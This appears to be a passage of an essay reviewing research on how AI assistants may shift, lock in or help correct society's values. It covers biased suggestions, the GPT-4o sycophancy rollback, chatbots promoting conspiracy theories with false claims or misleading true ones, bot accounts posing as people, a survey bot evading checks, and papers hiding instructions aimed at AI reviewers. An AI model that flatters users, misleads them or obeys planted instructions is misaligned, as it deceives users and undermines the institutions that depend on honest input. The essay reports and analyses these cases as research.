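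The researchers chose the bias in these experiments, so the results are not examples of drift. Commercial assistants probably have weaker biases, which may vary by topic. But participants mostly failed to notice a deliberate bias, so they would probably not notice an accidental one either. The most important gap is that the researchers measured only short-term effects, so they don't know whether the shift lasts for weeks or whether repeated use adds to it. A person who accepts suggestions every day for five years might drift a long way, or might move by half a point in the first week and then stop.

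*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* examines repeated exposure to a biased AI. In one experiment, people judged 300 groups of faces as more happy or more sad, and saw the AI's answer after each judgement. They changed their own answer about 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed. Before they saw any AI answers, they had shown a small bias of their own, which decreased with practice. However, people may be harder to sway on issues they feel strongly about, such as the death penalty, than on whether a group of faces looks happy.

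### A shared source of error

A small bias matters more when many people get it from the same source. Suppose a million people each ask a different friend about a moral question, and each friend's answer moves them by about 10 points in a random direction. Most of these influences cancel out, so average opinion moves by about 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points. If they all ask the same assistant instead, and it moves each of them by 1 point in the same direction, average opinion moves by 1 point. Each person gets less biased advice than before, but average opinion moves 100 times as far.

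This is the kind of dependence between voters that undermines Condorcet's jury theorem. It would also be hard to notice, because users who compared the assistant with their friends would correctly conclude that the assistant was more reliable.

The comparison is too favourable to friends, because their errors are seldom independent. Most people in a slave society learned the same justifications of slavery from their parents and neighbours. AI mainly gives a shared source of error to groups that used to make different mistakes. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a scientific paper whose author and reviewers all use language models. If they rely on the same model, a reviewer may miss the same faults as the author.

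Developers could also create a common bias by giving every assistant the same set of values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind studied this possibility with a mathematical model. They represent a person's values as a point in space and assume that different values suit different communities. If the values that best suit two communities are +1 and −1 on some scale, and their members influence each other strongly enough, everyone ends up near 0, which suits neither. Building the same values into all assistants has a similar effect even if people hardly influence each other. The researchers suggest that developers avoid this by using principles that vary with context.

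### Assistants that keep people's values from changing

An assistant that adapts to each user avoids pulling everyone toward the same values, but it may hold users to the values they already have. For example, a woman who has always put her career first might have an assistant that has learned to plan her week accordingly. If her father fell ill and she began to wonder whether work matters as much as she thought, the assistant could keep suggesting ways to protect her working hours, based on what she had always wanted before.

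In Tomašev and colleagues' main model, conditions such as the age of the population keep changing, and the values that best suit those conditions change too. At each step, a person closes 5 per cent of the gap between his values and the ones that would suit him best. His AI assistant closes 10 per cent of the gap between its estimate of his values and his actual values, and its influence moves his values 10 per cent of the way back towards that estimate.

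Without the assistant, he would stay 20 steps behind the changing conditions, because 5 per cent of a 20-step gap moves him forward by one step each time. The assistant's picture of him is 10 steps out of date, so it pulls him back by one step. He now needs a forward pull of two steps to keep up, which takes a gap of 40. In general, the number of steps by which he lags behind is

(α + λ) / (λw),

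where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is the speed at which it updates its picture of him, and w is the speed at which he learns from his circumstances. If α rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the lag grows from 40 steps to 120. A step has no fixed length, so we can't convert these figures into years.

The user may not notice a problem. The gap between his values and the assistant's picture of them stays at 10 steps however hard the assistant pulls, so the assistant seems to understand him as well as ever. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding how outdated the picture is. In their formula for how often people use an assistant, a mismatch can reduce use to 29 per cent of the time, but only to 78 per cent if flattery hides four-fifths of it.

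The researchers also simulated a sudden change in conditions. People whose assistants had a weak pull adapted quickly. Those whose assistants had a strong pull were still far behind when the simulation ended 120 steps later, and still using their assistants heavily. This delay is not necessarily lock-in, because if conditions then stay the same, the assistant eventually catches up with its user and stops holding him back. With the standard learning speeds and a strong pull, the equations imply that the remaining gap eventually halves about every 90 steps, compared with every 14 without an assistant.

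#### What happens when institutions follow public opinion

People's values also affect the conditions they live in, because institutions respond to public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues let institutions close part of the gap between current conditions and the population's average values at each step. If institutions close 5 per cent of the gap, social conditions change at half the speed they otherwise would, even without assistants, because institutions follow people whose values are still catching up. Assistants with the standard pull reduce that fraction to a third, and assistants with a strong pull reduce it to a seventh. The researchers call this double stagnation. More responsive institutions make it worse, because they more closely follow a public whose assistants are holding it back.

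This is a serious problem for the objection from institutions if a society is moving away from a value error. Winning people over was already the slowest step in most of the historical cases, and the assistants make it slower without arguing against the reform or censoring anyone.

But the same pull would slow a society that was moving towards an error. In the model, the best values to hold are those that suit current conditions, and sharing a prejudice can suit a person's conditions very well. If AI assistants had kept Americans in 1907 attached to older views about who may have children, sterilisation laws might have spread more slowly. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change can be morally necessary, so their result concerns how fast values change, not whether the change is an improvement.

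They suggest that an assistant should pull less on a user who is struggling to adapt, and update its picture of him faster. In their equations, the assistant does this by measuring how far his values are from the ones that would suit him best. A real assistant would already need to know which values would suit him best, and people disagree about that. The researchers also warn that rapid adjustments could make the system swing back and forth.

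Comparing the two models reveals another drawback of faster learning. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant that learns quickly from its user does less to hold the user back. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, an AI that gives more weight to what people tell it is more likely to cause lock-in. The first model describes how fast an AI learns from one person, and the second describes how much weight it gives to everyone's opinions, so a developer could in principle adjust them separately. But a company that trained its models more heavily on recent conversations might hold users back less while making lock-in more likely.

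### When moral restraint in AI changes its users

Restraint by AI might also change which preferences survive in a population. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who use AI agents to deal with each other. Both sides do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if their partner does. Each person chooses between a moral AI, which cannot cheat, and an unconstrained one, and both can see which kind the other has chosen.

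With the payoffs in Ao and Wu's example, cooperation without AI requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators. If only 40 per cent are, they don't trust strangers enough to cooperate, so everyone cheats. Moral AI solves this problem because a conditional cooperator who meets someone who uses it knows she will not be cheated. In equilibrium, 70 per cent of the conditional cooperators adopt it.

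Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and exploit conditional cooperators, earning an average of about 2.1 points per encounter compared with the cooperators' 1.3. Ao and Wu assume that preferences spread when the people who hold them earn more, so the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40 per cent towards about 17 per cent, at which point nobody wants the moral AI any more. Without the moral AI, everyone would have kept cheating, but the share of people willing to cooperate would have stayed at 40 per cent.

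The result assumes that people must deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse partners who use unconstrained AI, there is an equilibrium in which everyone adopts moral AI and selfish people have no advantage, but in other equilibria selfish people keep their advantage. Ao and Wu have no data on whether preferences spread this way, and parents and schools may matter much more than earnings.

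## How AI could weaken or strengthen the correcting institutions

Values can drift even while every institution keeps working. The objection that institutions will correct this drift assumes that they will keep working, but AI can also damage them directly, by distorting the signals they respond to or by replacing the people who would have noticed a mistake. Some of this damage has already happened, but the worst of it is still a prediction.

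### Synthetic participants

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation carried by Government Technology, the comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

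The agency's staff contacted about 175 of the listed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of listed senders who had not sent a comment could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The agency did not definitively conclude that AI had written the comments. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) appeared in March, nine months after the vote.

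Regulators were receiving fake public comments before language models existed. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal proposal about internet regulation were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. AI makes such campaigns harder to spot, because each message can be different. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent American state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. The reply rates for the two groups of emails differed by less than 2 percentage points.

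AI accounts posing as people have also joined public debates. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran such accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Over about four months ending in early 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

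Opinion polls are vulnerable to AI too. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that answered online surveys and passed 99.8 per cent of the checks meant to catch bots and careless respondents. He calculated that adding between 10 and 52 false answers would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. He did not show that anyone had manipulated a poll this way.

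Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, predict a more ambitious kind of deception. They define a malicious swarm as AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Such accounts could make one opinion look popular in many separate communities at once, and people who follow their peers might then adopt it. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the precedent is weak. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses Mali and Ethiopia, still calls swarms a "plausible near-future escalation".

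Fake comments can also discredit the genuine complaints that expose value errors. An agency fooled by 20,000 comments may give less weight to the next 20,000, even if real people wrote them. The air quality district is considering a system to verify that a human sent each comment. This would stop some fraud but could discourage people who are afraid to give their names, such as workers who want to complain about an employer.

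### Too many papers and too few reviewers

In science, the scarce resource is reviewers' attention. Suppose each reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw in a paper, independently of the others. Three reviewers will all miss it 22 per cent of the time. If submissions rise by half and the number of reviews stays the same, each paper gets two reviewers instead of three, and both will miss the flaw 36 per cent of the time.

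Kusumegi and colleagues estimated in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025) that researchers posted at least a third more papers after they started using these models. Sophisticated prose used to be a rough sign of good work, but among papers written with AI, those with more sophisticated prose were less likely to be published. Editors therefore have more submissions to sort and can no longer sort them quickly by the quality of the prose.

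Reviewers use AI as well. Pangram Labs, which sells software that detects AI-generated text, estimated that AI had fully written 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Some authors have tried to exploit this. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive.

### Doubt about genuine evidence

In 1863 abolitionists circulated a photograph of the scarred back of a man who had escaped from slavery in Louisiana. Defenders of slavery could say that his case was unusual, but they could not easily call the picture fake. Someone who sees footage from inside a slaughterhouse today can dismiss it as AI-generated. Wrongdoers benefit from this, and the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call that benefit the liar's dividend.

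Politicians already try to discredit real evidence by calling it fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such claims work in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it. The experiments took place before AI could produce convincing video cheaply, so viewers may now be more willing to believe a politician who calls a real video fake.

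### Experts and officials who defer to models

In October 2025 two American federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft court orders with serious errors. Lawyers in both cases had noticed the errors, and the judges had withdrawn the orders. This kind of deference to AI is fairly easy to correct because the orders are public and an opposing party has a reason to read them closely. A mistake in an internal document might last much longer. Employees of the US Food and Drug Administration have told reporters that Elsa, an AI system the agency uses in its work on drug approvals, invents studies.

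Experts who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22 per cent of the patients they examined without AI. This is some of the best evidence so far that professionals might lose skill in this way, though it is not proof, because the patients in the two periods may have differed.

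### A death sentence for civic institutions

Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) combine many of these worries into one argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They define an institution as the shared norms and mostly unwritten rules of a field such as medicine or law, which organisations such as hospitals and courts put into practice. Under this definition, a court can stay open and process more cases than ever while the institution of law decays.

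They begin with expertise, arguing that AI harms an institution whether its answers are right or wrong. When AI gives the right answer, employees get less practice and pass on less of what they know to their successors. When it gives the wrong answer, somebody has to find and fix the mistake, or it spreads.

AI also hides the rules an organisation uses to make decisions. If an AI system rejects a patient's insurance claim, she may learn only that she has to pay, and she can't argue against a rule she has never seen. There is also no employee who might have thought the rule unjust and said so. Hartzog and Silbey's example of such an employee is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed his orders in 1983 by declining to report what looked like an American missile attack but was a false alarm.

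Finally, they argue that AI isolates people from their colleagues and so weakens the trust that lets them disagree productively. They cite a survey of workers who had received careless AI-generated work from a colleague. Afterwards, 54 per cent saw the colleague as less creative and 42 per cent as less trustworthy.

Hartzog and Silbey conclude that AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". They expect even the best uses of AI to substantially harm these institutions.

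The point about hidden rules is the most important for self-correction. A legislature can amend a sentencing law that is too harsh on a particular group. If the harshness comes from a model that judges consult, defendants may not be able to show that it exists. The Polish study gives some support to the claim about expertise. Hartzog and Silbey's further claim that AI can only recombine old knowledge is less secure, because it rests on what systems could do in 2025 and earlier. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus admires their paper but thinks its argument applies only to today's generative AI.

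#### Compared with what

Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* summarises the strongest objection, which comes from Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School. He questions the baseline Hartzog and Silbey use to judge AI. They describe universities as engines of free inquiry and courts as guarantors of accountability, but real universities and courts often fall short. If AI is compared with an ideal institution, almost any change looks like damage. For example, a chatbot that gives mediocre legal advice is worse than a competent lawyer, but many people can't afford a lawyer and would otherwise get no advice.

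The law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell. He thinks Perlman's question is somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey's main contribution is to show how AI affects the norms and relationships that hold institutions together. But he objects that these were decaying before AI, which in his view is speeding up the decline. His example is The New York Times in 2020, when reporters revolted against a decision by the separate opinion section and the publisher gave in. Horwitz also observes that the two sides follow different rules for decisions under uncertainty. Perlman weighs harms against benefits case by case, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as applying a precautionary principle because the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible.

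For self-correction, the right baseline for answering Perlman's question is how well institutions actually corrected errors before AI. They did so slowly and unreliably. AI could still make them slower, but Hartzog and Silbey have not measured any such change. Because their claim covers even the best uses of AI, one clear case in which AI leaves an institution better at finding its mistakes would refute the claim in its strongest form.

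### Conversations that correct false beliefs

The best-known evidence that AI can help people correct their mistakes comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons in a conversation of about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

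This result left open whether the model had succeeded because it was right or because it was persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale and, for chatbots promoting the theory, the share of factual claims that an AI fact-checker rated false.

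| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The experiments replicate the finding that AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but also show that most models can increase it about as much on average. With the safeguards removed, arguing against a theory produced fewer small shifts in belief than arguing for it, but more large ones. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16 per cent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

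Instructing the model to argue accurately cut its power to mislead people by almost two-thirds, with no clear loss in its power to correct them. Part of the drop came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the conspiracy theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Another model, GPT-5.2, did this without being told to be accurate. When researchers told it to argue for the conspiracy theory, it did so in only 21 per cent of conversations. Overall, people assigned to these conversations ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

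#### Corrections and what people say in public

After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But every participant received the correction straight away, which rarely happens outside an experiment. If an AI raises belief by 13.6 points and a correction lowers it by 19.2 points among those it reaches, the correction has to reach about 71 per cent of the people misled to return average belief to its original level.

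In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance. Both models had nonetheless changed private beliefs a great deal. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing something that may be false because it can damage their reputation.

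That caution protects public debate from false claims, and a defender of free speech could find that encouraging. It may be less useful for correcting values. The first people to object to a common practice also risk their reputations, so if an AI persuaded someone that the practice was wrong, that person might keep quiet for the same reason.

### Mediation, fact-checking and peer review

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps people who disagree find a statement they can all accept. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The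 system then uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. If one statement would beat every other head to head, it wins. Members criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms to produce a revised statement.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and the process left groups less divided. The revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms while keeping the majority's position. However, the human mediators were not professionals, and the system did not check whether what people wrote was true. It looked for statements the group would endorse, so its value for correcting errors depends on who is in the group. For example, it could help a group of slaveholders agree on a well-written defence of slavery.

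Later work shows both demand for such tools and resistance to them. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's proposals. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes. But in a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to take part in a deliberation run by AI and expected its quality to be lower. If people who distrust AI stay away, an AI mediator may produce agreement only among those who already trust it.

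AI fact-checking has had mixed results. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed political headlines to about 2,000 Americans, some of whom also saw ChatGPT's judgement of each one. The model identified about 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its judgements did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. When the model mistakenly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less, and when it gave no clear verdict on a false headline, they believed the headline more. An accurate checker can therefore fail to improve people's beliefs if they also trust its mistakes.

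The evidence on peer review is more encouraging. At the ICLR conference in 2025, the organisers ran a randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews. An AI system read some of the reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers, for instance where a criticism was too vague to act on. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, which became about 80 words longer on average. The trial did not establish that the conference made better decisions about which papers to accept. Reviewers kept control of their reviews and could ignore the advice, which probably explains why the system did not weaken their judgement in the way that Hartzog and Silbey fear. But a feedback tool does not prevent reviewers from using another AI tool to write their reviews, and the estimate that AI had written a fifth of the reviews in full is for the same conference a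 year later.

### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

Developers can correct an AI system much faster than a legislature can change a law. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking medication.

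| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledges the problem, and OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The restoration is complete |

The correction took five days from the start of the release. Users were the first to notice the problem publicly, but according to OpenAI, some expert testers inside the company had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, users in a trial seemed to like the update, and the company had no specific test for flattery. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

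OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the ratings created a feedback loop that reinforced flattery and weakened another signal that had kept it in check. Public complaints acted as a correcting feedback loop.

Only OpenAI could end the episode. Users could complain or leave, but no court or regulator took part, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI to explain what had gone wrong. The company could act quickly because it had kept the old version and could restore it without anyone's permission. The same concentration of power would let a developer introduce a bias overnight and keep it for as long as it liked.

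The flattery was also unusually easy to notice, and people were posting examples of it within days. A slight bias on a moral question would produce no such examples, and people who used biased writing assistants in experiments mostly thought the suggestions were balanced. Even when users do complain, they may not be asking for a correction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and some had become attached to it. Commercial pressure led the company to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Commercial pressure had also led it to remove the most flattering version of GPT-4o that April.

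### Whether manipulation is easier than defence

In 2018 Wei Dai gave a reason to expect that AI would be better at manipulating people than at protecting them. A manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the intended values or begun to act in the manipulator's interest, so an AI can learn to manipulate by trial and error. A defender needs to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to measure that difference. Cutting a person off from all outside contact would keep manipulators away, but it would also stop the person's moral development.

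Experiments have confirmed that persuasion is easy to measure and to train for. Hackenburg and colleagues made a chatbot more persuasive using a reward model that needed only people's ratings before and after earlier conversations. The GPT-4o episode also fits the argument. OpenAI could count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training improved those ratings at the expense of honesty. Only a few testers had sensed that honesty was slipping.

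But honest persuaders can use a measure of changed minds just as well. Costello and colleagues found that most models could raise and lower belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts, so on factual questions the manipulator has no clear advantage within a single conversation. An honest persuader can also measure whether the model's claims are true. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the balance shifted in favour of the truth.

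Schroeder and colleagues think manipulators would still win an open contest between swarms of AI accounts, because social media rewards outrage and fear, and because honest groups will not impersonate people or exploit their emotions. Their argument is about how far messages spread and which tactics each side will use. The experiments tested neither, so the argument is compatible with a tie between the two sides once a conversation has begun.

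Checking individual claims also misses a good deal of manipulation. When GPT-4o tried to promote a conspiracy theory with accurate arguments, it kept 64 per cent of its usual effect. It chose facts that sounded suspicious and left out the context that would have explained them. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. In the most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard model, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points. Training a model to make only true claims may therefore make it better at paltering.

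Wei Dai's argument is stronger for values than for facts, because a fact-checker can't rate the claim that loyalty matters more than fairness. An assistant that favours loyalty could tell users true stories in which loyalty turned out well and omit the others, and no existing test would reliably distinguish this from good advice.

But a defender may not have to know which values are right. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, hearing a correction reversed people's shifts towards falsehood but not their shifts towards the truth. Developers could therefore train a model by rewarding it only for changes of mind that last after the person has heard an independent source give the best reply. They could measure this almost as easily as a manipulator measures success. However, a skilled manipulator might learn to prepare people against the reply, and nobody has tested whether rebuttal changes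 mistaken moral views as readily as it changes belief in conspiracy theories.

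## Whether correction can keep pace

Even a reliable test for manipulation helps only if people act on the results in time. Whether correction can keep pace depends on how fast an error grows across a society and how soon institutions respond. We learn little by comparing the decades that correction took in the historical cases with the minutes it can take a chatbot to shift someone's view, because one conversation moves one person slightly and most of the effect fades.

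Mathematicians describe races of this kind with delay differential equations, in which the current rate of change depends partly on how things stood some time ago. A standard textbook is Jack Hale and Sjoerd Verduyn Lunel's *Introduction to Functional Differential Equations* (1993). Two of the simplest equations can illustrate the correction of values, though only with made-up numbers.

### An error under steady pressure

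Let E be the size of a value error, in points on a 0 to 100 scale of average opinion. Suppose that some influence, such as a lean shared by popular AI assistants, adds d points to the error each year. Institutions push back in proportion to the error, but they respond to it as it was τ years ago, because people need time to notice it and organise. If k is the strength of the correction, then

dE/dt = d − kE(t − τ).

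With k = 0.1, institutions each year remove a tenth of the error that existed τ years earlier. The push and the correction balance when the error E equals d/k, but a long delay can prevent the error from ever settling there. In *Delays effects in dynamical systems and networks*, Michiels gives the example of someone adjusting a shower. The water takes time to travel through the pipe, so a person who keeps turning up the hot tap until the water feels right will soon find it too hot.

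Bertram, in *Delay-Differential Equations*, derives the longest delay at which such a system still settles. Let u be the distance from the resting level, so that du/dt = −ku(t − τ). Trying a solution of the form e^(λt) gives

λ = −ke^(−λτ).

Disturbances die out if every solution λ has a negative real part. At the boundary between dying out and growing, λ = iω, and the error swings by a constant amount. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives cos ωτ = 0 and ω = k sin ωτ. The smallest solution is ωτ = π/2 with ω = k, so the error settles only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. At the boundary, a full swing takes 4τ, so the correction arrives a quarter of a swing late. It is therefore strongest just as the error passes its resting level, and it pushes the error further past that level.

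Suppose d is 1 point a year and k is 0.1, and the error starts at zero. With a delay of 5 years, the error rises to about 10.4 points in year 19 and then settles at 10. With a delay of 20 years, it reaches 25 points in year 30. By year 68 society has overcorrected to 11 points on the opposite side, and by year 105 the original error has returned and reached 39 points. If the original error was overly harsh punishment, punishment would be too lenient during the overcorrection.

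Making institutions respond more strongly doesn't solve this problem. Doubling k to 0.2 halves the error's resting level to 5 points, but it also halves the longest tolerable delay, from nearly 16 years to nearly 8. Institutions with a 20-year delay could stop the swings by halving k from 0.1 to 0.05, but the error would then settle at 20 points. Michiels adds that no value of k can make disturbances fade at a rate faster than 1/τ. With a delay of 46 years, the time from the first British society against the slave trade to the Slavery Abolition Act, disturbances would halve every 32 years at best.

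The same equation appears in *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022), a model of COVID-19 restrictions that respond to past infections. In this model, the strength of the response depends on how long people stay infectious. If they are infectious for 10 days on average, control becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 16 days.

### An error that feeds itself

A steady push is a mild assumption. If people who hold an error pass it on to AI systems, which pass it on to more people, the error grows in proportion to its own size:

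dE/dt = rE − kE(t − τ).

Here r is the rate at which the error would grow if nobody opposed it. Without a delay, any k greater than r would shrink the error. With a delay, k must also stay below a ceiling, since too strong a response overshoots. Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, gives a new proof of the exact condition, which the mathematician N. D. Hayes first found. For an error that grows by 5 per cent a year, and so doubles about every 14 years, the condition gives these limits:

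| Delay | Strengths of correction that work |
|---|---|
| None | Any above 5 per cent a year |
| 5 years | 5 to 28 per cent |
| 10 years | 5 to 12.7 per cent |
| 19 years | 5 to 5.4 per cent |
| 20 years or more | None |

The range closes when τ reaches 1/r. Suppose that k equals r and the error is rising by 1 point a year. Institutions are responding to a figure that is τ years old and therefore τ points too low, so their correction falls short of the error's growth by rτ points a year. If rτ is greater than 1, the error rises faster than before and the shortfall widens. A stronger response overshoots, and the new error in the opposite direction grows in the same way.

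An error that grows at rate r doubles every 0.69/r years, so the delay limit of 1/r is about 1.44 doubling times. With a 46-year delay, institutions can therefore keep pace only with errors that take more than about 32 years to double. If an error doubled every year, institutions would have to respond within about 17 months.

### What these equations leave out

Opinion can't move beyond the ends of the scale, so real swings could not widen forever. Bertram discusses an equation for a population whose growth slows as it gets crowded, but only after a delay. When the delay is too long, the population swings by a constant amount instead of growing without limit. A self-reinforcing error would likewise stop growing once nearly everyone held it. Institutions that had failed to contain it might still reverse it later, as they did with the acceptance of slavery. The equation therefore shows when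 institutions can't keep an error small, but it doesn't show when correction becomes impossible.

A historical correction lag is also different from τ. The 46 years between the first British society and the Act include decades in which campaigners were already changing people's minds. A weak correction with no delay could take just as long. If institutions removed 5 per cent of the current error each year, they would need 46 years to remove 90 per cent of it. On this reading of the British case, institutions of the same strength could contain errors that take more than 14 years to double, rather than more than 32. This strengthens the objection from institutions, but they still could not contain an error that doubled every five years.

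Institutions can also act on forecasts. An experienced person in the shower turns the tap back before the hot water arrives, and Michiels shows that an exact prediction cancels the effect of the delay. A regulator does something similar by testing a model before its release. But a small misjudgement can make a forecast of a self-reinforcing error badly wrong. If an error doubles every 10 years, a misjudgement of 1 point today grows to about 24 points over 46 years. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) also warns that a controller designed for a known delay may amplify the problem if an additional delay appears.

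The biggest gap is that nobody has measured r for changes in values caused by AI. Bertram describes how researchers used a delay equation to explain periodic breathing, in which deep and shallow breaths alternate because the brain responds late to carbon dioxide in the blood. They measured the relevant quantities in patients, and the equation correctly predicted swings for those with periodic breathing. For values, we don't even know whether r is positive. The lock-in model by Qiu and colleagues gives a reason to think it could be, but its steps don't correspond to years. The experiments on persuasion mostly found effects that faded within months. If errors fade by themselves, r is negative, and by Nishiguchi's condition no delay can make the system unstable as long as k is no larger than the rate of fading.

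### When a correction comes too late

Eventual correction is enough only if nothing irreversible happens first. Suppose that an uncorrected error has a 1 per cent chance of leading to lock-in each year. A society that takes 46 years to correct it has a 63 per cent chance of avoiding lock-in, compared with 95 per cent for a society that takes 5 years. If the annual chance is only 0.01 per cent, even the slower society avoids lock-in more than 99 per cent of the time. People who agree about how slow institutions are can therefore disagree about whether the slowness matters if they estimate the annual risk differently.

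*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, explains why AI might raise this chance. Ideologies compete for followers, and those that tell people to convert others and keep their children in the faith tend to grow. This selection is now fairly weak because people pass on beliefs imperfectly and true ideas have some advantage. Persuasive AI could help people pass on beliefs more reliably and reduce the advantage of true ideas. If 80 per cent of each generation keeps its parents' ideology, about a third of the original share is left after five generations, compared with 95 per cent if 99 per cent of each generation keeps it. People who fear manipulation by a rival's AI would also have a reason to let their children use only AI that shares their own views. In the essay's worst case, people end up in isolated groups that can no longer reason together, or under a stable authoritarian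 state.

The essay also explains how persuasion that fades could have lasting effects. An AI could persuade someone to trust it above other sources and to come back before the effect wears off. A weekly conversation could be enough, although no experiment has tested this.

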